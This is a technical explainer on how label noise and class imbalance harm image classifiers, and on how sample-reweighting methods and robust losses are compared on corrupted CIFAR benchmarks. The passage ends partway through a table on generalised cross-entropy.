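# Training classifiers on corrupted labels and imbalanced classes: how sample-reweighting defences are compared on CIFAR benchmarks

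## How wrong labels and rare classes damage a trained classifier

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its makers usually label a collection of pictures and adjust the classifier until its answers match the labels. Wrong labels do predictable harm, and so do classes with far fewer pictures than others. Both faults are common. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) names crowdsourcing systems and search engines as sources of wrong labels, and describes real collections as long-tailed, meaning that a few classes hold most of the data.

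Many proposed repairs change how much each training image counts. Researchers compare them mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, public sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Both sets are balanced and almost all their labels are right, so an experimenter can mislabel a known share of the training images or remove a known share from some classes, train a classifier on the altered set, and test it on intact images.

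### Scores, losses and gradients

A neural network computes one score per class for each picture. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a photograph of a cat gets scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck.

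The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the labelled class:

loss = −ln(probability of the labelled class)

The loss on the photograph is 0.41 if it is labelled "cat" and 2.41 if it is labelled "truck". The loss is zero when the network gives the labelled class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

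Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each quantity in the network increases, and each training step moves those quantities a little in the opposite direction. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the list of probabilities and *y* is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat photograph, this is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) with the right label and (0.665, 0.245, −0.910) with the label "truck". If one step subtracts these numbers from the scores, the right label raises the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.77, while the wrong one lowers it to 0.45 and raises the probability of truck from 0.09 to 0.30.

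A real step changes the network's parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers from which it computes the scores, so a correction for one picture also shifts the scores of similar pictures. The label enters this calculation only through *p* − *y*, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, so a wrong label does all its damage through that term. Each step usually uses a small random batch of pictures, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Plain training, the baseline for all the comparisons that follow, minimises this loss with every picture counted equally.

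### Memorisation, and what the network learns first

A large network can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label and trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test images, so training accuracy alone does not reveal that labels are wrong. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

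Fitting labels one by one in this way, without using any pattern that the images share, is called memorisation. It also happens when only some of the labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing.

Networks fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set had become high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They also found that dropout, which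 switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorising of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

The form of the gradient accounts for much of the order in which a network learns, with correct labels first and wrong ones later. Early in training, *p* − *y* (the predicted probability minus the label) has a similar size for every picture, so the majority sets the direction. Correct labels within a class push the same way, whereas the pushes from random wrong labels tend to cancel out. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, also gives this explanation. Once the network fits the correct labels, the wrong labels have more influence on training. Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures have the right label and 40 a wrong one, and that the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on all of them. For the labelled class, each correct picture then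 contributes a push of 0.01, or 0.6 altogether, while each mislabelled picture contributes at least 0.99, or nearly 40 altogether.

Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided the data have nearly as many dimensions as points. They also observed it in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

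*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial inputs with two patches, one carrying the class signal and one filled with random noise. It proves that at the end of a first stage of training, the network assigns every training input to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Stopping there guarantees a low test error, and a small loss at that point identifies the correctly labelled inputs. If training continues until the loss nearly vanishes, the network fits a constant share of the wrong labels, and the test error is at least half the smaller of the two label-flipping probabilities. This lower bound depends partly on the set-up, because the test inputs contain noise patches taken from the training inputs, so memorising those patches increases the test error.

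Baygorrea and Gomes (November 2026) measured the gap between the two stages in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate. They replaced labels only with wrong ones, so the noise rate here equals the share of wrong labels.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of the best | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
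|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 of the runs with 40% noise, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200 it had fitted 98% of their wrong labels. Final test accuracy is close to the share of correct labels in the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes picked the epoch for the "best" column by test accuracy, so its figures are an upper limit that a practitioner could not count on reaching. Digits are easy to classify, and the loss of accuracy on photographs may differ in size.

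Liu and Lu (2026) found an exception to this order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around at a fixed number), and the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat sooner than the right ones. The same thing happened briefly on MNIST. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after the first epoch was 10.87% on the mislabelled images and 2.86% on the others; one epoch later it was 6.47% and 46.29%. Each epoch was a single step because these networks trained on the entire training set at once, and Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. CIFAR experiments normally use small batches, so it remains reasonable to assume that their networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Co-teaching and many related defences rely on this because they exploit the head start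 of correctly labelled examples, as *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) notes.

### How a rare class loses

A rare class suffers even when every label is right. Suppose a training set has 5,000 cats and 50 trucks, an imbalance factor (largest class size divided by smallest) of 100. The network cannot yet tell the two apart and gives "truck" a probability of 0.02 on every picture. Each truck pushes the truck score up by 0.98, and each cat pushes it down by 0.02. The cats' pushes add up to 100 and the trucks' to only 49, so the score falls. The pushes balance only when the probability of "truck" is about 0.01, the share of trucks in the data.

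If a network has learned from its training set that cats are 100 times as common as trucks, a picture must be 100 times more typical of trucks than of cats before the network rates the two classes equally likely. This moves the boundary between the classes far into the region where the trucks lie, so the network classifies doubtful pictures as cats. On a test set with equal numbers of cats and trucks, the learned odds are wrong, and almost all the resulting errors are trucks misclassified as cats.

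A network also forms features, the intermediate values from which its last layer computes scores, late for rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network separated the two large classes by step 40 and the large classes from the small ones by step 150, but it began to separate the two small classes only at step 183. When they multiplied each image's loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its class, all the classes improved together, by about step 70.

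Zhao and Thrampoulidis explained the delay with a simplified linear model, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the table of training labels. That strength is greater for the large classes by roughly the square root of the imbalance factor. With a factor of 100, the network needs about ten times as long to separate two rare classes as two common ones. The model treats the features as freely adjustable numbers and leaves out the images, so it can explain why the network learns rare classes late but can't predict whether features learned from ten images will work on new ones.

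### The weighted loss, and two rules that contradict each other

The most direct way to act on either fault is to give each training image its own multiplier, a sample weight, and to minimise the weighted loss:

weighted loss = *w*₁ × loss₁ + *w*₂ × loss₂ + … + *w*ₙ × lossₙ

Plain training gives every image the same weight. An image's weight also multiplies its gradient, so it sets how strongly the image affects the network's update. A weight of 0 removes the image, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as adding a second copy. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.1 on the mislabelled cat would reduce its push towards "truck" from 0.910 to 0.091. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) allows no negative weights, because minimising a negative loss usually makes training unstable.

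Choosing the weights is difficult because many methods compute them from the loss, and wrong labels and class imbalance call for opposite rules, which Ren and colleagues described as "two contradicting ideas". To counter wrong labels, the weight should fall as the loss rises, because a correctly labelled image is likely to have a small loss once the network has learned the common patterns. Self-paced learning, which begins with the easy examples, follows this rule. Images of rare classes tend to have larger losses, so to counter imbalance the weight should rise with the loss. Two older techniques, hard example mining and the focal loss, do this by concentrating training on badly classified images.

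In the three-class example, with scores 2, 1 and 0 and the label "truck", the picture may be a cat with a wrong label or a genuine truck from a class so rare that the network still mistakes trucks for cats. The loss is 2.41 in both cases, and *p* − *y* is also the same. Any rule that computes the weight from the loss alone must therefore give both pictures the same weight, although the mislabelled cat should count for less and the truck for more.

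Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, plotted the losses of images in a copy of CIFAR-10 with both wrong labels and rare classes. Correctly labelled images of rare classes had large losses, much like those of mislabelled images in common classes. Training longer does not reliably separate the two groups, because a network is slow both to fit wrong labels and to learn rare classes. Weighting classes by size also has limits. If 100 of 5,000 cat images are labelled "truck" and there are only 50 real trucks, a larger weight on the truck class applies to twice as many cats as trucks.

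Labels can be wrong by accident or on purpose, so the problem concerns security as well as data quality. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set, and any rule that gives extra weight to images with a high loss helps the attacker.

Ren and colleagues argued that the problem is ill-defined unless the method has some unbiased sample to refer to, and they proposed learning the weights from a small trusted set with balanced classes and labels believed to be correct. Cao and colleagues instead apply stronger regularisation, meaning tighter limits on how closely the network may fit the images, wherever the data are sparse or uncertain. Mislabelled and rare images both benefit from this, so the method does not need to tell them apart.

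## How the damaged CIFAR training sets are made and scored

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, who created both sets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes them as labelled subsets of the larger 80 million tiny images collection. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each of its classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images per class.

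Because the test set is balanced, test accuracy equals the average of the per-class accuracies, and a class with 50 training images counts as much as one with 5,000. Some papers report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. For example, Shu and colleagues (2019) reported 70.36% accuracy for plain training on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100, and a follow-up, *CMW-Net* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), listed the matching error of 29.64%.

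### Making some classes rare

The usual recipe removes images so that the classes shrink by a constant ratio. Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026), in *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, write the size of class *i* as

n_i = n / β^(i/(c − 1))

Here *n* is the number of training images per class at the start, β is the imbalance factor, *c* is the number of classes, and *i* runs from 0 to *c* − 1. The exponent is 0 for class 0, which keeps all its images, and 1 for the last class, which keeps *n*/β. Other papers write the same rule as *n* × μ^i, with μ between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100, μ is about 0.6, so each class has about 60% as many images as the one before it. The classes with the most images are called head classes, and those with the fewest are called tail classes.

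The first row of figures below starts from 5,000 images per class and drops fractions.

| Images per class at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,997 | 1,796 | 1,077 | 645 | 387 | 232 | 139 | 83 | 50 | 12,406 |
| 4,900 | 4,900 | 2,937 | 1,760 | 1,055 | 632 | 379 | 227 | 136 | 81 | 49 | 12,156 |

Sugawara and colleagues report a total of 12,156 images instead of 12,406. Papers with the smaller total appear to have held out 100 images per class before applying the formula, since starting from 4,900 images per class gives exactly 12,156. The same starting point gives exactly the 16,683 images that Sugawara and colleagues report for an imbalance factor of 20. The 1,000 held-out images match the number they needed for their trusted set and for choosing between designs.

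Besides making some classes rare, the recipe discards three quarters of the training data at a factor of 100, so part of any fall in accuracy comes from having fewer images overall. On CIFAR-100, the smallest class has about five images at a factor of 100 and two at a factor of 200. Step imbalance, a less common alternative, uses only two class sizes. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) covers both kinds of imbalance.

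### Uniform noise, and the two meanings of "40%"

To add uniform noise, which many authors call symmetric noise, an experimenter goes through the training images and, with a fixed probability *p*, replaces each label with one drawn at random from the classes. The stated noise rate is *p*. The share of labels that end up wrong depends on whether the draw can return the true class. If it can, one replacement in *c* comes out right, and

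share of wrong labels = p × (1 − 1/c)

If the replacement label is drawn uniformly from all classes, including the true one, a stated noise rate of 40% makes 36% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on CIFAR-100. If the draw excludes the true class, 40% are wrong on both.

Papers differ on whether a label's random replacement can be the true class. Shu and colleagues (2019) change a label to "a random class". Their 2022 follow-up draws from all possible labels, as do Sugawara and colleagues, and *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (Koyun, 2026) draws from all 10 classes. Ren and colleagues flip a label to any *other* class, as does *Delving into Sample Loss Curve to Embrace Noisy and Imbalanced Data* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022). *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the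 ambiguity by defining the noise rate as the fraction of training images whose label differs from the true one.

| Paper | What the replacement can be | Wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at a stated 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues (2018) | any other class | 40% |
| Shu and colleagues (2019) | any class | 36% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2022) | any other class | 40% |
| Shu and colleagues (2022) | any class | 36% |
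| Hong and colleagues (2025) | rate defined by the labels that are wrong | 40% |
| Sugawara and colleagues (2026) | any class | 36% |
| Koyun (2026) | any class | 36% |
| *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) | an incorrect class | 40% |

The table follows the papers' wording, and the code behind an experiment may differ. For example, Hong and colleagues cite Meta-Weight-Net for their types of noise, although under Meta-Weight-Net's wording the label drawn can be the true class.

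The gap of four percentage points widens as the stated rate rises. At a stated 90% on CIFAR-10, a draw from all ten classes leaves 19% of each class's images correctly labelled, against 9% for each wrong label, so the true class is still about twice as common as any other label. If the draw excludes the true class, all ten labels are equally common, at 10% each, and the labels contain no information about the true class. Shu and colleagues (2022) report 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a stated 90%, which is possible only with a draw that can return the true class.

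A single table can also mix the definitions when authors copy results from earlier papers. Shu and colleagues (2019) report 86.92 ± 0.19% for the method of Ren and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 40% uniform noise. Ren and colleagues had published the same figure, so it was probably copied. By the wording of the two papers, 40% of the labels were wrong in the original run, while 36% were wrong for the other methods in the later table.

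### Flip noise, to one class or a few

Flip noise changes labels only to particular classes. In the simplest form, which Sugawara and colleagues use, each class has one fixed target, and the experimenter changes a label to that target with probability *p*. Shu and colleagues (2019) use a two-class flip, in which each class has two targets and a label changes to each with probability *p*/2. They describe the two targets as similar classes but pick them at random. Jiang and colleagues adopt the same scheme for CIFAR-10 and call it "flip2".

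These recipes can differ greatly in difficulty even at the same stated rate, because a network can learn the correct label more easily when the wrong labels are spread across many classes than when they are concentrated in a few. The table shows how each recipe labels the images of one CIFAR-10 class at a stated rate of 40%.

| Type of noise | Images that keep the right label | Largest share with the same wrong label |
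|---|---|---|
| Uniform, any class | 64% | 4% |
| Uniform, other classes only | 60% | 4.4% |
| Two-class flip | 60% | 20% |
| One-class flip | 60% | 40% |

In a one-class flip, a wrong label becomes more common than the right one once the noise rate passes 50%. The threshold is two thirds for a two-class flip and 90% for uniform noise restricted to the other classes of CIFAR-10. Experiments with flip noise therefore often stop at 40%, while those with uniform noise go to 80% or beyond.

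Ren and colleagues study a background flip, in which labels from every class can change to one chosen background class. It is meant to imitate annotators who overlook an object and leave its picture in the background class. The flip also makes the classes uneven. On a full CIFAR-10 training set with a 40% flip rate, nine classes each lose 2,000 of their 5,000 images to the background class. The background class then has 23,000 images, 78% of them wrongly labelled, while every other class has 3,000, all correctly labelled. Label noise alone therefore produces an imbalance factor of 7.7. Images that truly belong to the background class can't be mislabelled, so the share of wrong labels in the whole set is again 36%.

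Asymmetric noise often means any flip noise, but it can also mean replacing labels only with those of similar classes, to imitate the mistakes people make. Shu and colleagues (2022) use this narrower sense. Suppose an experimenter relabels 40% of the birds as airplanes and no airplanes as birds. The bird class shrinks to 3,000 images, all correctly labelled, and the airplane class grows to 7,000, of which 2,000 are birds. In Shu and colleagues' sets, too, the clean classes were the small ones. The stated rate can again be higher than the share of wrong labels. If an experimenter flips labels in only five of the ten classes, a rate of 40% makes 20% of all labels wrong.

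### Noise that depends on the picture

In the recipes so far, the chance of an error depends at most on the class, so a clear photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabelled as a blurred one. Feature-dependent noise makes ambiguous images more likely to be mislabelled. It requires an estimate of each image's probability of belonging to each class. The experimenter then replaces some labels with the image's second most likely class, and the chance of replacement depends on the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

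Shu and colleagues (2022) use three formulas for this probability. One is ½ − ½*d*², where *d* is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the runner-up. A clear picture with *d* = 0.9 has a 9.5% chance of getting the wrong label, and a doubtful one with *d* = 0.1 has a 49.5% chance. Wrong labels are therefore more common near the boundary between two classes, where correctly labelled images also tend to have a high loss, which makes the wrong labels harder to detect by their loss. Shu and colleagues tested overall noise levels of 35% and 70%, and also combined the 35% level with a further 30% of uniform or asymmetric noise.

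All these recipes produce simpler errors than people make. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the two sets labelled by human annotators, provide a check on these recipes, and Hong and colleagues use both.

### Which damage comes first

To make a training set with both imbalanced classes and wrong labels, experimenters usually remove images from the classes first and add the wrong labels afterwards. Sugawara and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and the recipe in *CARE* (2026) all follow this order. The order matters a great deal for the tail classes. For example, CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 100 has 12,406 images. Suppose 40% uniform noise is then added, with the new labels drawn from all ten classes. Of the 50 images in the smallest class, 32 keep the right label, while 494 of the other 12,356 images (4%) are wrongly given that class's label. The smallest class now appears to have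 526 images, of which only 6% belong there, and the largest appears to have about 3,500, of which 92% belong there. The imbalance factor calculated from the noisy labels is less than 7.

If the experimenter instead corrupts the full set first and then thins it according to the corrupted labels, the smallest class has 50 images, of which 32 are labelled correctly and 18 wrongly. The number of correctly labelled images in that class is the same as when thinning comes first, but it has 18 mislabelled images instead of 494. A weight based on class size would also behave quite differently in the two cases, because the apparent class sizes barely reflect the true ones when the noise is added after thinning.

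*CARE* and *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) also cover joint noise, usually defined so that a mislabelled example is more likely to be assigned to a large class than a small one. Most mislabelled examples therefore end up in the head classes, and the tail classes contain far fewer of them than under uniform noise.

### Networks, training length and trusted images

Most experiments use a residual network, or ResNet, in which each group of layers adds a correction to its input. The number in the name is the number of layers, which is a poor guide to the network's size. ResNet-32, designed for CIFAR, has about 0.46 million parameters, while ResNet-18 is wider and has about 11 million. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and about 36.5 million parameters. Many studies of noisy labels use PreAct ResNet-18, which normalises values before each convolution instead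 of after it. ResNet-32 remains common. Sugawara and colleagues use it, and *Gradient Perturbation* (2026) uses it for its long-tailed and noisy-label tests.

The main set-ups for CIFAR-10 differ as follows.

| Paper | Network | Length of training | Trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues (2018) | WRN-28-10 for uniform noise, ResNet-32 for background flip | 60,000 steps; 80,000 steps | 1,000; 100 |
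| Shu and colleagues (2019) | WRN-28-10 for uniform noise, ResNet-32 for flip noise and imbalance | 40 epochs; 60 and 100 epochs | 1,000 for noise, 100 for imbalance |
| Jiang and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-32 | 200 epochs | 1,000 |
| Hong and colleagues (2025) | ResNet-18 | 300 epochs | none |
| Sugawara and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-32 | 100 epochs | 1,000 or 200 |
| Koyun (2026) | ResNet-18 | 50 epochs | none |

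These choices change the scores even when the data are intact. With plain training on undamaged CIFAR-100, Shu and colleagues (2019) reached 70.50% with ResNet-32 and 79.95% with WRN-28-10. On undamaged CIFAR-10, their ResNet-32 reached 92.89%, while Koyun's larger ResNet-18 reached 82% to 87% after plain training, depending on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Comparing accuracy figures from different papers therefore means little without accounting for the set-up, which can also change which method scores highest.

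The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time, affects how much a network memorises wrong labels. Experimenters typically start with large steps and cut them by a factor of ten once or twice. Ren and colleagues saw the accuracy of plain training fall quickly after the first cut in their background-flip experiment, as the network began to fit the wrong labels. In the uniform-noise runs of Shu and colleagues (2019), the cuts came after epochs 36 and 38 of 40, so the network trained with smaller steps for only four epochs. Hong and colleagues made their first cut after 100 epochs and then trained for another 200.

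The trusted set usually comes from the original CIFAR training images, with their original labels. A trusted set of 1,000 images is small compared with the 50,000 training images, but it can contain more images of a rare class than the training set does. At an imbalance factor of 100, a CIFAR-10 trusted set with 100 images per class has twice as many images of the rarest class as the training set. In Shu and colleagues' (2019) CIFAR-100 experiment at a factor of 200, the smallest class had two training images and ten trusted ones. Training normally and then briefly continuing on the trusted images gave 38.22% accuracy, slightly better than the 37.91% from their learned weights. Because a trusted set provides extra information, a fair comparison has to give the same trusted images to every method. Ren and colleagues did this by continuing to train the competing networks on the trusted images.

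Shu and colleagues (2022) do without separate trusted images. In every epoch, they treat the ten training images with the lowest loss in each class as trusted, because networks tend to learn correct labels first. This needs no extra labelling, but some of the chosen images may be mislabelled.

### Repeated runs

The wrong labels, the network's starting weights and the order of the images are all random, so repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores. Ren and colleagues averaged five runs, as did Shu and colleagues (2019) in their noise experiments. Shu and colleagues (2022) and Sugawara and colleagues used three, and Koyun used between three and eight. Scores can vary widely when the training set has both wrong labels and imbalanced classes. For one of their weighting networks, at an imbalance factor of 100 with 40% uniform noise, Sugawara and colleagues report an average of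 58.03% with a standard deviation of 4.93 points. With three runs, the standard error of that average is nearly three points, as large as many of the gains that papers report.

Papers differ in what they report after the ± sign. Ren and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the average, while Shu and colleagues (2019) give the standard deviation across runs. Koyun reduces the variation between runs by giving every optimiser the same wrong labels in matching runs, and then compares the runs in pairs.

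### Which epoch counts

A network's accuracy changes during training as it memorises wrong labels, so its score also depends on when the experimenter measures it. Experimenters commonly use one of three rules to choose when to measure.

- **Last-epoch accuracy** is the test accuracy at the end of training, and it includes whatever harm memorisation has done by then. Shu and colleagues (2022) use it in their comparison with the published results of other methods.
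- **Last-ten-epoch accuracy** is the average test accuracy over the final ten epochs, which smooths out chance variation from one epoch to the next. Shu and colleagues use it for their own runs in the same paper.
- **Best-epoch accuracy** is the test accuracy at the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, that scored highest during training. Koyun sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them, and reports its test accuracy.

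The rules for choosing a checkpoint give similar results when a network's accuracy has levelled off. Otherwise the results can differ widely. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 40% noise, accuracy at the best and last epochs differed by about 30 points. They picked the best epoch using the test set, whereas Koyun's procedure uses only data that a practitioner could have. Sugawara and colleagues choose the checkpoint using the trusted set, which a practitioner with such a set could also do.

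A validation set can be useful even if its labels are as noisy as the training labels. Ren and colleagues used 5,000 images with the same type of noise to monitor training and tune the competing methods. Suppose 40% of the validation labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and the network's mistakes are unrelated to them. The predictions of a network with a true accuracy of 90% then match 54.4% of the validation labels, and those of a network with 80% match 48.9%. Both scores are much too low, but they still rank the networks correctly. Flip noise makes validation scores less reliable, because a network that has learned to repeat the flips also matches the wrong validation labels.

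### One score for many settings

A setting is one combination of noise type, noise rate and imbalance factor. Jiang and colleagues proposed mean accuracy to summarise a whole grid of settings:

mean accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_S) / S

Here A₁ to A_S are the test accuracies in the *S* equally weighted settings. The CIFAR-10 grid has 18 settings, which combine six imbalance factors from 1 to 200 with three rates of two-class flip noise (0%, 20% and 40%). The CIFAR-100 grid has 12, which combine three imbalance factors (1, 10 and 20) with four rates of uniform noise (0%, 20%, 40% and 60%). Plain training beat several of the specialised methods on this measure.

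## Losses and rules that discount suspect labels, and what can be proved about them

Some defences against wrong labels replace cross-entropy with a loss that penalises the model less for giving a label a low probability. Others adjust the loss using the probability of each kind of labelling error, or train mainly on images with a low loss. Researchers have proved guarantees for replacement and adjusted losses, but support for training on low-loss images comes mostly from experiments.

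### The transition matrix

Proofs about label noise describe the errors with a noise transition matrix *T*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an image of class *i* carries the label *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that labels are right. If uniform noise makes 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, every diagonal entry is 0.6 and every other entry is 0.4/9, or about 0.044. If instead 40% of each class is relabelled as one other class, each row has one 0.6, one 0.4 and eight zeros.

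A single matrix can describe label noise only if the chance of an error depends on the true class and not on the particular image. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) call this assumption an approximation in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. It suits classes such as dog breeds, which non-experts confuse whichever photograph they see, but not feature-dependent noise.

### Losses that add up to a constant

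*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves that symmetric losses can tolerate uniform label noise even when the noise rate is unknown. A loss is symmetric if, for any image, its values under all possible labels add up to the same constant *C*, whatever probabilities the network outputs.

The proof takes a few lines. Let η be the share of labels that end up wrong and *c* the number of classes. An image keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and gets each of the *c* − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(*c* − 1), so

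expected loss = (1 − η) × (loss under the true label) + η/(c − 1) × (sum of the losses under the wrong labels)

For a symmetric loss, the sum in the last bracket is *C* minus the loss under the true label. Substituting this and averaging over all images gives

noisy risk = ηC/(c − 1) + (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × clean risk

Risk is the average loss over the whole population of images, with either noisy or true labels. The first term is the same for every network, so if the factor in front of the clean risk is positive, the network with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. The factor is positive when η is below (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 90% for CIFAR-10.

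With *c* = 10 and η = 0.4, the factor is 1 − 4/9 = 0.556, so the noise shrinks the differences between networks to 56% of their size but leaves their order unchanged. If the replacement labels are drawn from all ten classes, a stated rate of 40% gives η = 0.36 and a factor of 0.6.

Mean absolute error meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability of the labelled class. Summed over all *c* labels, this is always 2*c* − 2. For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the three errors are 0.67, 1.51 and 1.82, which add up to 4. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its three losses add up to 4.22 for this photograph but would add up to 3.30 if the network gave each class a probability of one third.

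When noise differs between classes, Ghosh and colleagues' proof needs stronger conditions: the best network must have a clean risk of exactly zero, no single loss may exceed *C*/(*c* − 1), and the diagonal entry must be the largest in every row of *T*. Mean absolute error satisfies the limit on single losses. The clean risk cannot be zero if classes overlap, and the condition on *T* fails if more than 50% of a class's labels flip to one other class.

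### Why the proof does not rule out memorisation

These results concern averages over unlimited data, where even cross-entropy would cope with uniform noise. At η = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest average cross-entropy on the noisy labels gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044, so it still picks the right class. As Patrini and colleagues point out, a sufficiently flexible network should in principle need no correction, and the trouble comes from training on a finite sample.

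Because each image in a finite training set has one fixed label, a network can reach a mean absolute error of zero, the lowest possible value, by giving every training label a probability of 1, even if 40% of those labels are wrong. Memorising the training set therefore minimises a symmetric loss too. Ghosh and colleagues bound the extra test error from a finite sample, but the bound is useful only when the number of images is much larger than the network's VC dimension, a measure of the range of labellings it can fit. Networks that can fit random labels on all of CIFAR-10 do not meet this condition. The noise also multiplies the bound by the reciprocal of the factor above, so the bound is 1.8 times as large at η = 0.4 and 9 times as large at η = 0.8.

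Any protection on CIFAR must therefore come from how training proceeds. The gradient of mean absolute error with respect to the scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2*p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the given label. Labels with a small *p* therefore contribute little to each update. On MNIST with 60% of the labels wrong, Ghosh and colleagues' networks reached 98% accuracy with mean absolute error and 59% with cross-entropy.

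The same multiplier makes mean absolute error train poorly on CIFAR-100. At the start, a network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so every image's gradient, whether or not its label is correct, is about 2% as large as under cross-entropy. The gradient stays about that small for images the network finds hard, so the network learns little from them. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018), mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 with its labels intact, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Larger steps do not fix this, because they scale every image's gradient equally. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) multiplied mean absolute error by various constants on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform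 noise, and training still failed to converge.

### Generalised cross-entropy, a hidden sample weight

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a loss that lies between the two:

generalised cross-entropy = (1 − p^q) / q

with *q* between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, −ln *p*. At *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*, half the mean absolute error. Its derivative with respect to *p* is −p^(q − 1), which equals p^q × (−1/*p*), and −1/*p* is the derivative of cross-entropy. The gradient is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so each image gets a sample weight that the network recomputes at every step.

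| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, *q* = 0.7 | Generalised, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
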